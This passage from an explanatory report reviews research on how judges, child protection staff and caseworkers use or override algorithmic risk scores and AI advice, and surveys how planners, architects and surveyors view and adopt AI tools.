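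The Los Angeles caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, whereas about 90% of the participants in the Dutch school experiments rejected the score. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that pointed clearly to another teacher, while the caseworkers had only what they knew of unfamiliar rules. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An officer with a firm opinion on a house extension may therefore resist a tool's advice about it but readily accept advice on an obscure point of drainage law.

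### What role-playing and written scenarios leave out

Officials may also consult AI tools that their employer did not provide. A European Commission study based on 31 interviews in eight administrations found that civil servants often try commercial generative AI outside official channels. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) used an online exercise called the City Manager Game to study how people combine an employer's tool with a personal assistant. The 69 participants were people completing a university course assignment, not city managers. They made forecasts such as how many applications a city grant programme would receive. The researchers wrote all the advice in advance but gave it labels such as "enterprise AI" and "personal AI".

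When participants saw advice from both AI sources, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first estimate, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. When they saw only one source, the enterprise AI ranked first if all the forecasts were pooled (0.65, compared with 0.55 for both the personal AI and a human expert), but last if each participant's weight of advice was averaged (0.38, compared with 0.44 for the human expert, who ranked first). The game therefore doesn't show a clear preference for any source.

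It does show how a small inconvenience can discourage people from seeking advice. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but in only 25% of those with a ten-character code, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain it in any of these rounds. City staff might make more effort when a real decision depends on the advice, or less when they have many other cases waiting.

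Experiments with written scenarios, known as vignettes, have similar limits even when the participants are real officials. Researchers can change a surname and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible with real cases. But the scenarios usually put all the evidence on one page, so the experiments can't show whether an official would have looked for a document that contradicts the algorithm. The decisions also have no real consequences, such as a teacher losing a job or a suspect escaping. Selten and colleagues note that police officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, which could change how they use advice.

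Written scenarios also provide little evidence about how reliance develops. Each participant in the Dutch school experiments made one decision and never learned whether the score was right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials could defer more to algorithms after repeated experience with accurate ones.

Studies of daily work can detect behaviour that experiments using scenarios miss. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of real case discussions and found that staff disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in which caseworkers in Los Angeles could use a chatbot in their ordinary work and tended to use it less over time. An experiment that displays advice automatically can't detect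 such a decline, because participants see the advice whether or not they would have asked for it.

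## What happened when judges and child protection staff were given risk scores?

A risk score uses records of earlier cases to estimate how likely a person is to do something or to have something happen to them. A bail judge may see the estimated chance that a defendant will be arrested again before trial, and a child protection worker may see the estimated chance that a child will end up in foster care. These two fields have the best records of how officials respond to advice in their daily work. Courts and agencies keep the score, the official's decision and much of what happened next for tens of thousands of cases. In several places, a random draw or a change in the law determined which cases came with a score or recommendation, so researchers could compare similar cases with and without one.

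Most of these scores come from simple statistical models rather than current AI. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes almost all the court tools of the time as weighted checklists, which add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing would give 50%. Virginia's sentencing tool reached 58%, according to the study's *Online Appendix* (2023), and a machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from more data reached only 59%. The defendants had all committed fairly similar nonviolent offences, which makes it harder to predict which of them will reoffend. A child protection tool in Colorado reached 76%, but it predicted a different outcome, removal to foster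 care.

Records from three places show that officials often went against the advice. The Virginia figure comes from Stevenson and Doleac, and the bail figures come from Angelova and colleagues. The last row comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

| Place and decision | Advice | Officials went against it |
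|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing | Give probation or a shorter jail term | 56% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detain | 54% |
| Allegheny County, hotline calls | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves otherwise | 34% |

Judges in Virginia often rejected advice to be lenient, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city often rejected advice to be strict. The rejection rates alone do not show whether either group was right.

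### The missing outcomes

To evaluate an override, researchers need to know what would have happened if the official had followed the advice. They can't observe this for detained defendants, who have no chance to miss court or be arrested again.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) are rearrested or miss court. If the judge had followed a risk score, 80 people would still have been released, but ten of the original 80, including three of the 12, would have been replaced by ten whom the judge detained. Nine of the other 70 were rearrested or missed court, but we don't know how many of the ten detained defendants would have done so. The failure rate under the score could therefore be anywhere from 11% (9 of 80) to 24% (19 of 80), so we can't tell whether the judge or the score did better.

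This uncertainty can be large enough to make a study's results inconclusive. When Angelova and colleagues made the most and least favourable assumptions about the detained defendants in their data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

### Bail judges who overrode the score

Angelova and colleagues found a way to narrow that range in a study of 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool added up points for facts such as criminal history, age and current charges, then recommended release or detention. It recommended detention in 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. In about ten of every 100 cases, they detained someone the tool recommended releasing, and in about nine they released someone it recommended detaining.

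Court shifts largely determined which judge heard which case, so judges working at similar times saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. Suppose judges who release 80% of defendants with scores below some cutoff see 12% of them fail, and judges who release 90% see 13% fail. Extending that line to 100% suggests 14% would fail if judges released everyone below the cutoff. The researchers used this method to estimate how the score would have performed at each judge's own release rate. This kept judges from being counted as worse predictors just because they were more lenient than the tool's designers.

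On average, the share of released defendants who were rearrested or missed court was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than if the judges had released the same number of people by score. Only the top 10% of judges mentioned earlier did better than the score. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the score included. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants in unrelated cases, while the better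 judges did not. The weaker judges' release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

These results depend on the line staying straight up to 100%, and on judges considering only the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date, as local law required. A judge who detained people for other reasons would appear to predict these risks poorly, even if the judge predicted them well. However, the researchers found similar results when they looked separately at each type of misconduct and at defendants of different races and ages.

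Public pressure made judges follow the advice more but did not improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual habits, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

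Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist of nine risk factors that dozens of American counties use. A judge saw the score in some cases but not in others. The early results, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), showed little overall effect on decisions. The score appeared to make the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap. It made no substantial difference to racial disparities.

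Random assignment partly solves the missing-outcome problem because it makes the number of would-be offenders about the same in both groups, even though nobody knows that number. For example, a judge might see 1,000 defendants with scores and 1,000 without. If 130 people in the group without scores are released and then offend, but only 120 in the group with scores do, the judge detained about ten more would-be offenders in the group with scores. If the judge detained 30 more people overall in that group, about 20 of those extra detainees would not have offended.

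*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reanalysed the trial and found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model older than those of late 2026, would have made the decisions less accurate.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that a score beats most judges, possibly because the trial covered a single judge, who may have been unusually good. The two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the score ranked defendants by risk. A score that ranks people well can still lead to many mistakes if its designers set the threshold for strict treatment too low. The trial's early analysis suggested that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations might be too severe.

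### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges have several legal goals, unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who had one. In July 2002, courts across Virginia began giving risk scores to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison. The state set a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter. If a defendant scored below it, the court paperwork included a recommendation for an alternative such as probation.

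Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than otherwise similar defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges were therefore paying attention to the recommendation, even though they rejected it more often than they followed it.

The researchers then compared changes among eligible defendants with those among defendants whom the tool did not cover. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, including for people who were locked up for part of that time. This comparison avoids the missing-outcome problem because it measures whether the policy as a whole reduced crime, not whether each decision was correct. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges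 had become more lenient towards people with low scores but harsher towards those with high scores. The 2019 version also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this result. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been jailed five or more times as an adult added only nine. But courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame for what they do. Adopting the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the score, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. Judges gave up some crime prevention to avoid locking up more young people, which would look like a mistake if reoffending were the only measure.

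Other departures from the score are harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, after the researchers allowed for age, sex, employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting the score changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

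### Recommendations as protection from blame

Kentucky's bail reform shows that a recommendation can affect judges even when it contains no new information. The state's judges could already find out whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law made release without a cash payment the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation applied to 90% of cases, but judges had been granting this kind of release in only 32%. Judges could still override it by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

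Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The method for calculating the score stayed the same, and high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, served as a comparison group. Decisions to release without cash bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of this rise may have come from the law's new requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had not previously asked about. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised such decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

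They also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judge's share of the blame if a released defendant later offended. Some evidence from Virginia supports this. The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the tool was introduced. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score would help them defend a lenient decision. Neither study observed the judges' motives directly, though, and Kentucky's judges may just have been doing what the legislature asked.

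More lenient bail decisions do not always reduce the number of people in jail by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that in earlier studies of bail scores, incarceration fell much less than reformers had hoped or did not fall at all, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the advice.

Albright's study measures judges' decisions, not what defendants did later. It therefore avoids the missing-outcome problem, but it can't show whether the decisions improved. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by Albright, which found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the reform. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

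### Hotline staff who saw the wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child protection hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 on how likely the children were to be placed outside their home or to be the subject of another call. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, often by counting parts of a family's history as zero.

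No agency could ethically show staff false scores as an experiment, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how staff responded to them. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Staff investigated about 45% of calls in both periods, but they changed which calls they chose. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

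Staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label, but 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls that should have scored higher and 15% of the other investigated calls.

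The staff may not have realised that anything was wrong. They had heard the call and could still see the family's full records, so they could have produced the same pattern by reading the file and giving the score only modest weight. All of them had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might not do as well.

The study's measure of error is also weaker than the trials'. A "wrong" score was one that differed from what the model should have calculated, and such an error does not mean that the child was safe. The researchers could check investigators' findings, but only for families the investigators had visited. They saw little sign that staff were more willing to follow the tool for Black children than for white children, or for poorer families than for richer ones.

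In two later studies of the same hotline, researchers asked staff why they disagreed with the tool. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm missed. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the study's results on accuracy were mixed.

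In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed child protection staff and watched them work. Staff used details of the call that the tool did not, and they felt pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the tool too often. They also saw a mismatch between the tool's purpose and their own, because it predicted events over the following years while they worried about whether the child was safe now.

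### A trial that used hospital records

For *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but not the new allegation. Teams did not have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

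Hospital records helped solve the missing-outcome problem because they show injuries to children whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children in the group with scores later had about 13 injury-related hospital admissions per 100, compared with 17 in the other group, or 21% fewer. The main measure, which combined six types of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

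That is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had specified the six types of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them, and none of the six fell by a statistically significant amount on its own. They also found no clear effect on further reports to the agency or on removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to rule out an effect on removals.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more children with high scores, or more children overall, so an override log would have suggested that the score made no difference. But among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores came to less harm afterwards. The two groups were alike at the start, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with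 scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

There is a possible explanation in the teams' notes. When the score was available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to discuss timing, such as whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a quick summary of the family's past let teams focus more on the present. The benefits appeared almost entirely in the roughly half of cases where the notes recorded some uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that the score worked partly by reminding teams to think harder.

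The results on race are promising but rest on few children. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The gaps in harm between Black and other children, and between poorer and richer ones, also appeared to shrink, but these changes could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but the researchers traced that result to an error in how their software ran the test.

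### Why did overrides help in some places and not in others?

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre (2026) distinguishes whether an algorithm predicts better than a person from whether it improves the person's decisions. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a score with the score alone, while Grimon and Mills's trial compared social workers with and without a score. In the earlier example of 100 planning applications, the officer got 70 right alone, 79 with the AI's advice, and would have got 80 by always following it. A comparison like the trial's would show that the advice helped the officer, while one like Angelova and colleagues' would show that the officer did slightly worse than the AI alone.

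That is only part of the explanation, because Grimon and Mills also estimate that social workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done. One difference is the extra information people had. The Colorado and Allegheny teams knew what the caller had just reported, which is often the most important fact about a case and which the Colorado model could not use. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They had some facts that the score left out, but most judges used them badly.

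The decision-makers' goals also differed. The bail score predicted the only thing the law told judges to consider, so an override that increased misconduct was probably a mistake. In Virginia, judges also weighed how much blame a young offender deserved. In Colorado, the score predicted removal to foster care, but the team had to decide whether an investigation would help. A family with a high score may already have a social worker visiting every week, in which case another investigation would add little.

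Feedback probably matters too, but it does not clearly distinguish the successes from the failures, because judges and child protection staff are both more likely to hear about mistakes of leniency, such as a violent crime by a released defendant or a child's death after a closed case, than about needless detentions or investigations. The bail judges decided alone, whereas the child protection staff had to persuade a colleague. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously, and Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label. Having to explain an override to someone else may prevent some of the weaker ones, as it seemed to do for the demand forecasters who made only large adjustments they could defend. None of these studies tested this by varying who had to agree.

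## What do planners think of AI, and why were earlier planning tools little used?

Public planners often work among people who disagree about what a good result would be, whereas child protection staff agree that they are trying to keep children safe. Besides assessing applications, planners write the plans that decide where homes, shops and roads should go, and they consult residents, landowners and other public bodies. The Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI) is the British professional body for planners. Citing the property firm Savills, RTPI (2025) puts the average time to adopt an English local plan at seven years, and only 29% of authorities had an up-to-date plan in spring 2025.

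The larger choices in a plan, like many decisions on house extensions, often have no single right answer. Suppose a council needs land for 500 homes and must choose between a field beside a village and an old factory site on a busy road. Software can estimate the traffic, flood risk and building costs for each site, but it can't decide how much the villagers' view of the field should count against the new residents' air quality.

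Planners call a problem "wicked" when people can't agree on how to define it or on what would count as solving it. *The prospects of artificial intelligence in urban planning* (Sanchez, Shumway and colleagues, 2022) contrasts diagnosing a disease from an X-ray, which it considers a "tame" problem, with diagnosing urban blight, for which no straightforward criteria exist. A computer can learn to diagnose the disease from thousands of labelled X-rays, but someone has to decide what counts as blight before a computer can learn to identify it.

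### Fifty years of planning software

Researchers have offered planners computer tools since the 1960s, when they began building models to simulate how a whole city's land use and transport would develop. In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), the American planning scholar Douglass Lee argued that these models had achieved almost none of their goals. Lee thought that for every purpose the models were supposed to serve, planners could either get more information at less cost another way or ask a more socially useful question.

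Interest then moved to expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. *Planning on the Verge of AI* (2023) lists conditions a task should meet before anyone builds such a system for it. There must be genuine experts who can explain their methods and who agree on solutions. The problem should have clear limits and uncontroversial rules, and an expert should be able to solve it in a few minutes to a few hours. Checking whether a householder application is complete meets most of these conditions, while writing a local plan meets hardly any. Researchers who applied the list to urban planning concluded that few planning tasks qualified.

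Later tools, called planning support systems, combined maps, models and images to help planners compare options, often in workshops with other people involved in the decision. They were less ambitious than the early city models, but they were not widely used either. Vonk, Geertman and Schot (2005), in *Bottlenecks Blocking Widespread Usage of Planning Support Systems*, observed that researchers had mostly worked on supplying these systems and had rarely studied the demand for them. Vonk and Geertman (2008) were still advising planners and developers on how to close the gap. Much of this research came from the Netherlands, yet Schilder (2016), in *Planning support systems in urban development in the Netherlands*, found that Dutch planners still rarely used the systems.

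Over the same period, planners did adopt ordinary computers, in the 1980s, and geographic information systems (GIS), which store and display data on maps, in the 1990s. A general dislike of computers is therefore unlikely to explain why the other tools failed. Sanchez and colleagues note an argument that GIS succeeded mainly because it draws maps, and less because of its more sophisticated analysis. Planners had always needed maps, and the software let them make them faster.

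### Why did planners leave these tools unused?

The best-supported explanation is that the tools fitted the work badly. Planners described them as too detailed, rigid, slow and mathematically complex for making strategy, where the question may change halfway through. In a survey, people working in Dutch land-use and transport planning complained mainly about a lack of transparency and poor connections to the planning process rather than technical faults, so better forecasts alone would not have solved these problems.

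The tools probably fit planners' work poorly in part because researchers seldom developed them with planners. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed research on AI for planning and found only a few studies in which researchers worked directly with practising planners. One team used an algorithm modelled on ant behaviour to draw the boundaries of protected natural areas, but hardly mentioned planners except to say that experts should decide how much weight to give each factor. Choosing those weights is the difficult part of the job, because it means deciding, for example, how much a wetland matters compared with a road.

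Many planners also knew little about the systems. Vonk and colleagues found that potential users were often unaware of what was available, had no experience with it and had little intention of trying it. Schilder likewise identified unfamiliarity as an obstacle. Unfamiliarity could be a cause or a result of low use, since planners have little reason to learn about software that nobody in their office finds helpful. Researchers also had limited evidence of the systems' value. Pelzer (2017) pointed out that many studies had tested planning support systems in experiments or workshops instead of following their use in practice.

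Weak organisational support is a plausible third cause, although the available figures come from England in 2025, long after most of these tools appeared. Councils there spent 28.8% less on planning policy, after inflation, in the 2025 financial year than in 2010. In RTPI's survey of 2,217 members working in England, 66% of public-sector planners said their team lacked the capacity to meet demand frequently or all the time, compared with 31% in the private sector. Among all respondents, 47% reported a gap in their digital, data or GIS skills. Such a team would struggle to spend weeks preparing data for a model. However, staff shortages can also encourage adoption, and one council told RTPI that it used AI to "plug staffing gaps".

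The evidence that distrust kept planners from using earlier tools is the hardest to interpret. Planners who complained that models were opaque may have distrusted the forecasts, or they may have believed them but avoided using a model that nobody could explain to councillors or at a public inquiry. To distinguish these reasons, researchers would need to ask planners separately how accurate they thought a model was and whether they could defend using it.

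Chatbots remove some of these obstacles. Planners can start using them without specialist training, nearly everyone has heard of them, and they work with text, which planners spend much of their day on. An office can try one without building a model of its town. However, chatbots don't resolve the disagreement between villagers and future residents about where the homes should go.

### What do planners say about AI?

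Sanchez and colleagues published their survey in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, so it is now mainly of historical interest. They emailed 30,784 members of the American Planning Association, and 397 (1.3%) completed the survey. About 65% of respondents worked for public agencies. On scales from 0 to 5, respondents on average rated their knowledge of AI at 1.5 and its significance for planning at 3.2. Only about 7% said that they or their organisation planned to adopt AI in the near future.

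The researchers also asked whether any areas of planning were suitable or unsuitable for AI. Respondents named transport most often as suitable (87 mentions), followed by plan review (30). They named community involvement most often as unsuitable (110 mentions), far ahead of comprehensive planning (13), which came second. More than 40% of respondents said they did not know whether any areas were suitable, and a similar share did not know whether any were unsuitable.

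*Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (Raymond, Nummi and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail but has a much smaller sample. This Finnish study from April and May 2024 received 34 responses, 79% of them from municipal employees and 12% from people in private firms. The researchers had invited planning teams in all 53 municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants but reached only 16. Thirteen participants then discussed the results in an online focus group. Although ChatGPT had been available for well over a year, 42% of respondents had never used AI, and 78% had never used it in planning with public participation.

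Nearly all of the respondents surveyed by Raymond and colleagues (97%) agreed that AI could help planners analyse data from public participation, such as survey answers and comments on draft plans. Fewer (68%) agreed that it could help planners give feedback to residents. Only 52% agreed that it could help local decision-makers make informed decisions about land-use plans, while 33% were neutral and 15% disagreed. The survey had so few respondents that one person's answer moves these figures by about three percentage points, but the gap in agreement between analysing participation data and informing decisions is far larger.

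RTPI surveyed 337 planning authorities in England in summer 2025, and 65 replied. Of those 65, 74% intended to use specialist digital planning tools or AI, 3% did not, and 23% did not know. The question combined AI with other digital tools, so a council that wanted only a better online map could have answered yes. A senior official answered for each authority, reporting its intentions. The 48 authorities that answered yes are 14% of those RTPI contacted, and councils with digital projects may have been more likely to reply.

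When RTPI asked how authorities planned to use the tools, the most common answer was public engagement and consultation (27%), which included summarising responses to local plans. Validation, which means checking that an application is complete before an officer assesses it, was second (24%). Fewer mentioned administrative work with programs such as Microsoft's Copilot (18%) or report writing (9%). Some councils had not yet worked out what they wanted from AI, and some were waiting for a reorganisation of local government that could merge them with their neighbours.

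None of these three surveys measured reliance. An experiment could measure it by giving officers a set of letters and an AI summary that leaves out an important objection, then recording how many notice the omission.

### Comparing planners with architects and surveyors

Surveys of related professions suggest that AI use is spreading quickly, but their headline figures measure different things. Arup, an engineering and design consultancy, commissioned a survey of 5,000 planners, architects and engineers in ten countries. Building Design+Construction's *Arup survey of 5,000 design professionals reveals one-third use AI tools daily* reports that 42% of US respondents relied on AI daily, compared with a third globally. The article gives no separate results for planners, who may differ from the engineers and architects.

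The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA, 2025) asked architects how often their practice, rather than they personally, used AI in any way on current projects. It counted a practice as using AI unless the answer was "never", which produced the headline figure of 59%, up from 41% in 2024. That 59% consists of 24% that used AI only on the occasional project, 21% that used it on some projects, and 14% that used it on most or all of them.

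The share of practices using AI at least occasionally rose from 59% to 74% in 2026, as Croft and Benz (2026) report in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*. A Construction Industry Council notice, *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), wrongly describes these figures as the share using AI "for most projects". That wording would overstate regular use in 2025 about fourfold.

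The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) also asks about organisations but separates pilots from routine use. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) analysed 3,148 responses from early 2026, 1,883 from its construction survey and 1,265 from its commercial property survey. In both sectors, 39% of organisations were running early pilots, but the sectors differed in how many had moved beyond that stage.

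| Source | Whose use | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building Design+Construction, on Arup's survey | Individual planners, architects and engineers | Relying on AI daily | About 33% |
| RIBA, 2025 | Architecture practices | At least the occasional project | 59% |
| RIBA, 2025 | Architecture practices | Most or all projects | 14% |
| Croft and Benz, on RIBA's 2026 survey | Architecture practices | At least occasionally | 74% |
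| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Construction organisations | Pilots or more | About two-thirds |
| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Construction organisations | Regular use or more | 23% |
| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Commercial property organisations | Pilots or more | About three-quarters |
| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Commercial property organisations | Regular use or more | 35% |

Counting the organisations that use AI, rather than the individuals, also makes large organisations look more enthusiastic. If each architect had a 10% chance of using AI, independently of colleagues, a practice of five would have a 41% chance of including at least one user, and a practice of 50 would almost certainly include one. In RIBA's 2026 survey, according to Croft and Benz, 63% of small practices used AI, compared with more than 90% of those with at least 50 staff. Some of that gap could exist even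 if staff at small and large practices were equally keen. The same would apply to comparisons between small district councils and large city councils.

People who care about AI are probably more likely to answer these surveys. RIBA described the respondents to its first survey, in late 2023, as self-selecting. Other organisations also publicised the 2026 survey. For example, *RIBA AI Survey 2026* (2026), a notice from CIAT, the professional body for architectural technologists, linked to the questionnaire. Self-selection makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it would explain the rise between years only if the mix of respondents had also changed.

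The organisations behind the surveys have their own interests. Arup develops AI tools, uses AI in its consultancy work and called for more investment in AI for the built environment when it released its results. RICS recommends that surveyors follow its own AI standard. RTPI uses its findings to argue for more funding and training. In RIBA's 2025 survey, 95% of respondents disagreed that AI was an adequate substitute for professional judgement. They may well be right, but architects earn their living from that judgement, so most would probably say this whatever AI could do.

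Architects' answers about the quality of AI's work are more informative, because they show professionals using AI even though many doubt that it improves their work. In 2025, 58% of the practices that used AI had used it to help write specifications, the documents that set out a building's materials and standards. Only 16% of users agreed that it had made their specifications more accurate, while 50% disagreed. According to Croft and Benz, 73% of users reported higher productivity by 2026, but only 17% thought their designs were better. Architects seem to be adopting AI mainly because it saves time. Planners under similar time pressure could do the same without trusting its judgement more than they do now.

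### Which tasks would planners hand over?

Planners are most willing to use AI to process information. The American respondents favoured transport and demographic analysis, the Finnish ones analysis of public comments, and the English authorities mentioned consultation summaries and validation. Some of the Finnish planners already used AI to generate images, translate and proofread. They also saw potential in using it to draft parts of plan documents, although some thought it inappropriate for AI to generate the text of plan reports.

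Planners' views of AI depend on the purpose of a task as well as its type. Participants in the Finnish focus group welcomed AI images that showed what residents had asked for during a workshop, but had mixed views about using such images to illustrate the planners' own proposals. An image of a resident's idea can start a discussion, whereas a polished image of the council's scheme, with mature trees and no parked cars, could mislead people about what they will get.

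Planners are more reluctant to let AI make decisions or weigh one population group's needs against another's, uses that some of the Finnish respondents considered inappropriate. Views on using AI in negotiation are more mixed than the American survey suggests. Raymond and colleagues also asked about "humanised" AI, meaning systems that recognise and respond to emotions. Respondents knew of no such software in use for planning, but some thought it could help them anticipate conflicts, look for consensus or reply with empathy to angry residents. Others feared that it would manipulate opinion.

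Planners are cautious about AI because of concerns about accuracy, accountability and legitimacy. Accuracy came up most often for generative AI, and more than half of the Finnish respondents mentioned unintentional errors. Focus group participants considered AI more reliable for processing map data than for generating text or analysing written comments. They also worried that a system trained on foreign cities would propose solutions unsuited to Finland. Better models should weaken some of these objections, and models in late 2026 are much more capable than those the Finnish planners knew in spring 2024.

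Greater accuracy would not settle who is responsible for a decision. RTPI's March 2025 advice to its members leaves planners to decide how, when and whether to use AI tools, according to Specification Online's *RTPI releases best practice advice for planners working with AI* (2025). Daniel Slade, RTPI's head of practice and research, said that AI must "support, not replace" planners' professional judgement. RICS has gone further with a professional standard, in force since March 2026, that makes a named surveyor responsible for AI-assisted work. Storey and colleagues found that 26% of construction respondents and 19% of those in commercial property had not heard of the standard. One construction respondent worried that newly qualified staff were already using AI and "blindly trusting it".

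Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected have reason to accept how the council reached its decision. Finnish law requires municipalities to involve residents early in preparing a plan, and accurately predicting what they would say would not meet that requirement. Between a quarter and half of the respondents mentioned manipulation as a risk of humanised AI, and a similar share mentioned dehumanisation or unethical use. Respondents with little knowledge of AI identified a narrower range of risks, although the sample was too small for a statistical test. A planner's lack of objections may therefore reflect inexperience with AI more than considered trust.

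Planners can't easily leave the summaries to AI and keep the judgement themselves, because a summary affects what they weigh. Suppose 600 people comment on a plan for a town centre. Parking draws 400 complaints, while six wheelchair users explain that a new kerb would cut them off from the only accessible pharmacy. An AI summary could correctly report that most people were worried about parking and leave out the kerb. The planner would still make the recommendation, but without knowing about an objection that might have changed it. Some of the Finnish planners feared losing minority voices in this way.

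## What have AI trials in English planning offices shown?

English councils have tried AI on several of the tasks that planners say they would hand over, and on recommending decisions, which planners are warier about. The trials have produced many figures on time saved, a few on accuracy and almost none on how officers respond to the AI's advice.

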